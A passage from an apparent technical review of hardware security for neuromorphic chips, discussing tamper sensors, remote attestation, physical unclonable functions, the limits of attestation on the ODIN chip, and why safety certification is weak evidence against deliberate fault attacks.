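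The owner could switch off the hiding during a check, but an attacker who found the switch could use it too. A safer design would put the sensor inside the chip, where it can measure the trace before balancing, and report only whether the trace matched. *AdvScan* shows that a small microcontroller can run the analysis on its own, but a spiking chip with both the defence and the monitor still needs testing.

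### Tamper evidence, attestation and certification

Tamper sensors detect when someone opens a device. Breier and Hou mention a light sensor inside the package and a wire mesh in the resin that stops conducting when cut. These would make most laser attacks harder but do little against an electromagnetic pulse or a disturbance on an external supply pin. Focused X-rays can also reach the silicon through a closed package, though the equipment costs millions of dollars.

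A sensor needs power to respond, so a device that is switched off needs either a small backup battery or a seal that stays visibly broken after tampering. Erasing the weights when a sensor detects an attack protects them from theft, but it gives an attacker another way to disable the device.

Remote attestation lets someone at a distance check what a device is running. The checker sends a new random number. The device combines it with a digest of its software and weights, signs the result with a secret key and sends it back. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

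The method depends on a secret key, which faults and side channels can expose. One option is a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Sorrentino and colleagues review designs that use the natural variation of memristors for this purpose.

Attestation covers only what the device can read. On ODIN, that includes the weights but not the setting that stops learning. A temporary shift in the power supply would leave no trace in the weights or that setting. Detection is also slow on devices that are often offline. If a sensor connects once a month, an altered weight goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. A charger or phone could run the check more often. A drone could be blocked from taking off without a recent check, but an implant should not withhold treatment because it has lost its connection.

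Certification adds independent testing before sale. Analog Devices says that only fault insertion testing can validate the claimed coverage of a design that falls outside the safety standard. These tests mostly simulate accidental failures, whereas security laboratories assume a capable attacker. Breier and Hou describe laser fault injection as the laboratories' de facto standard for certifying security-critical parts. A high safety grade for a watchdog is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a deliberate attack.

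A certificate also describes the device as the laboratory tested it. New weights, from an update or from on-chip learning, can change which faults are harmful and which spike counts are normal. Attack equipment becomes cheaper during a product's life, and a device that rarely connects may never receive a fix. The maker of such a device has to build in enough protection at the start or plan for physical servicing.
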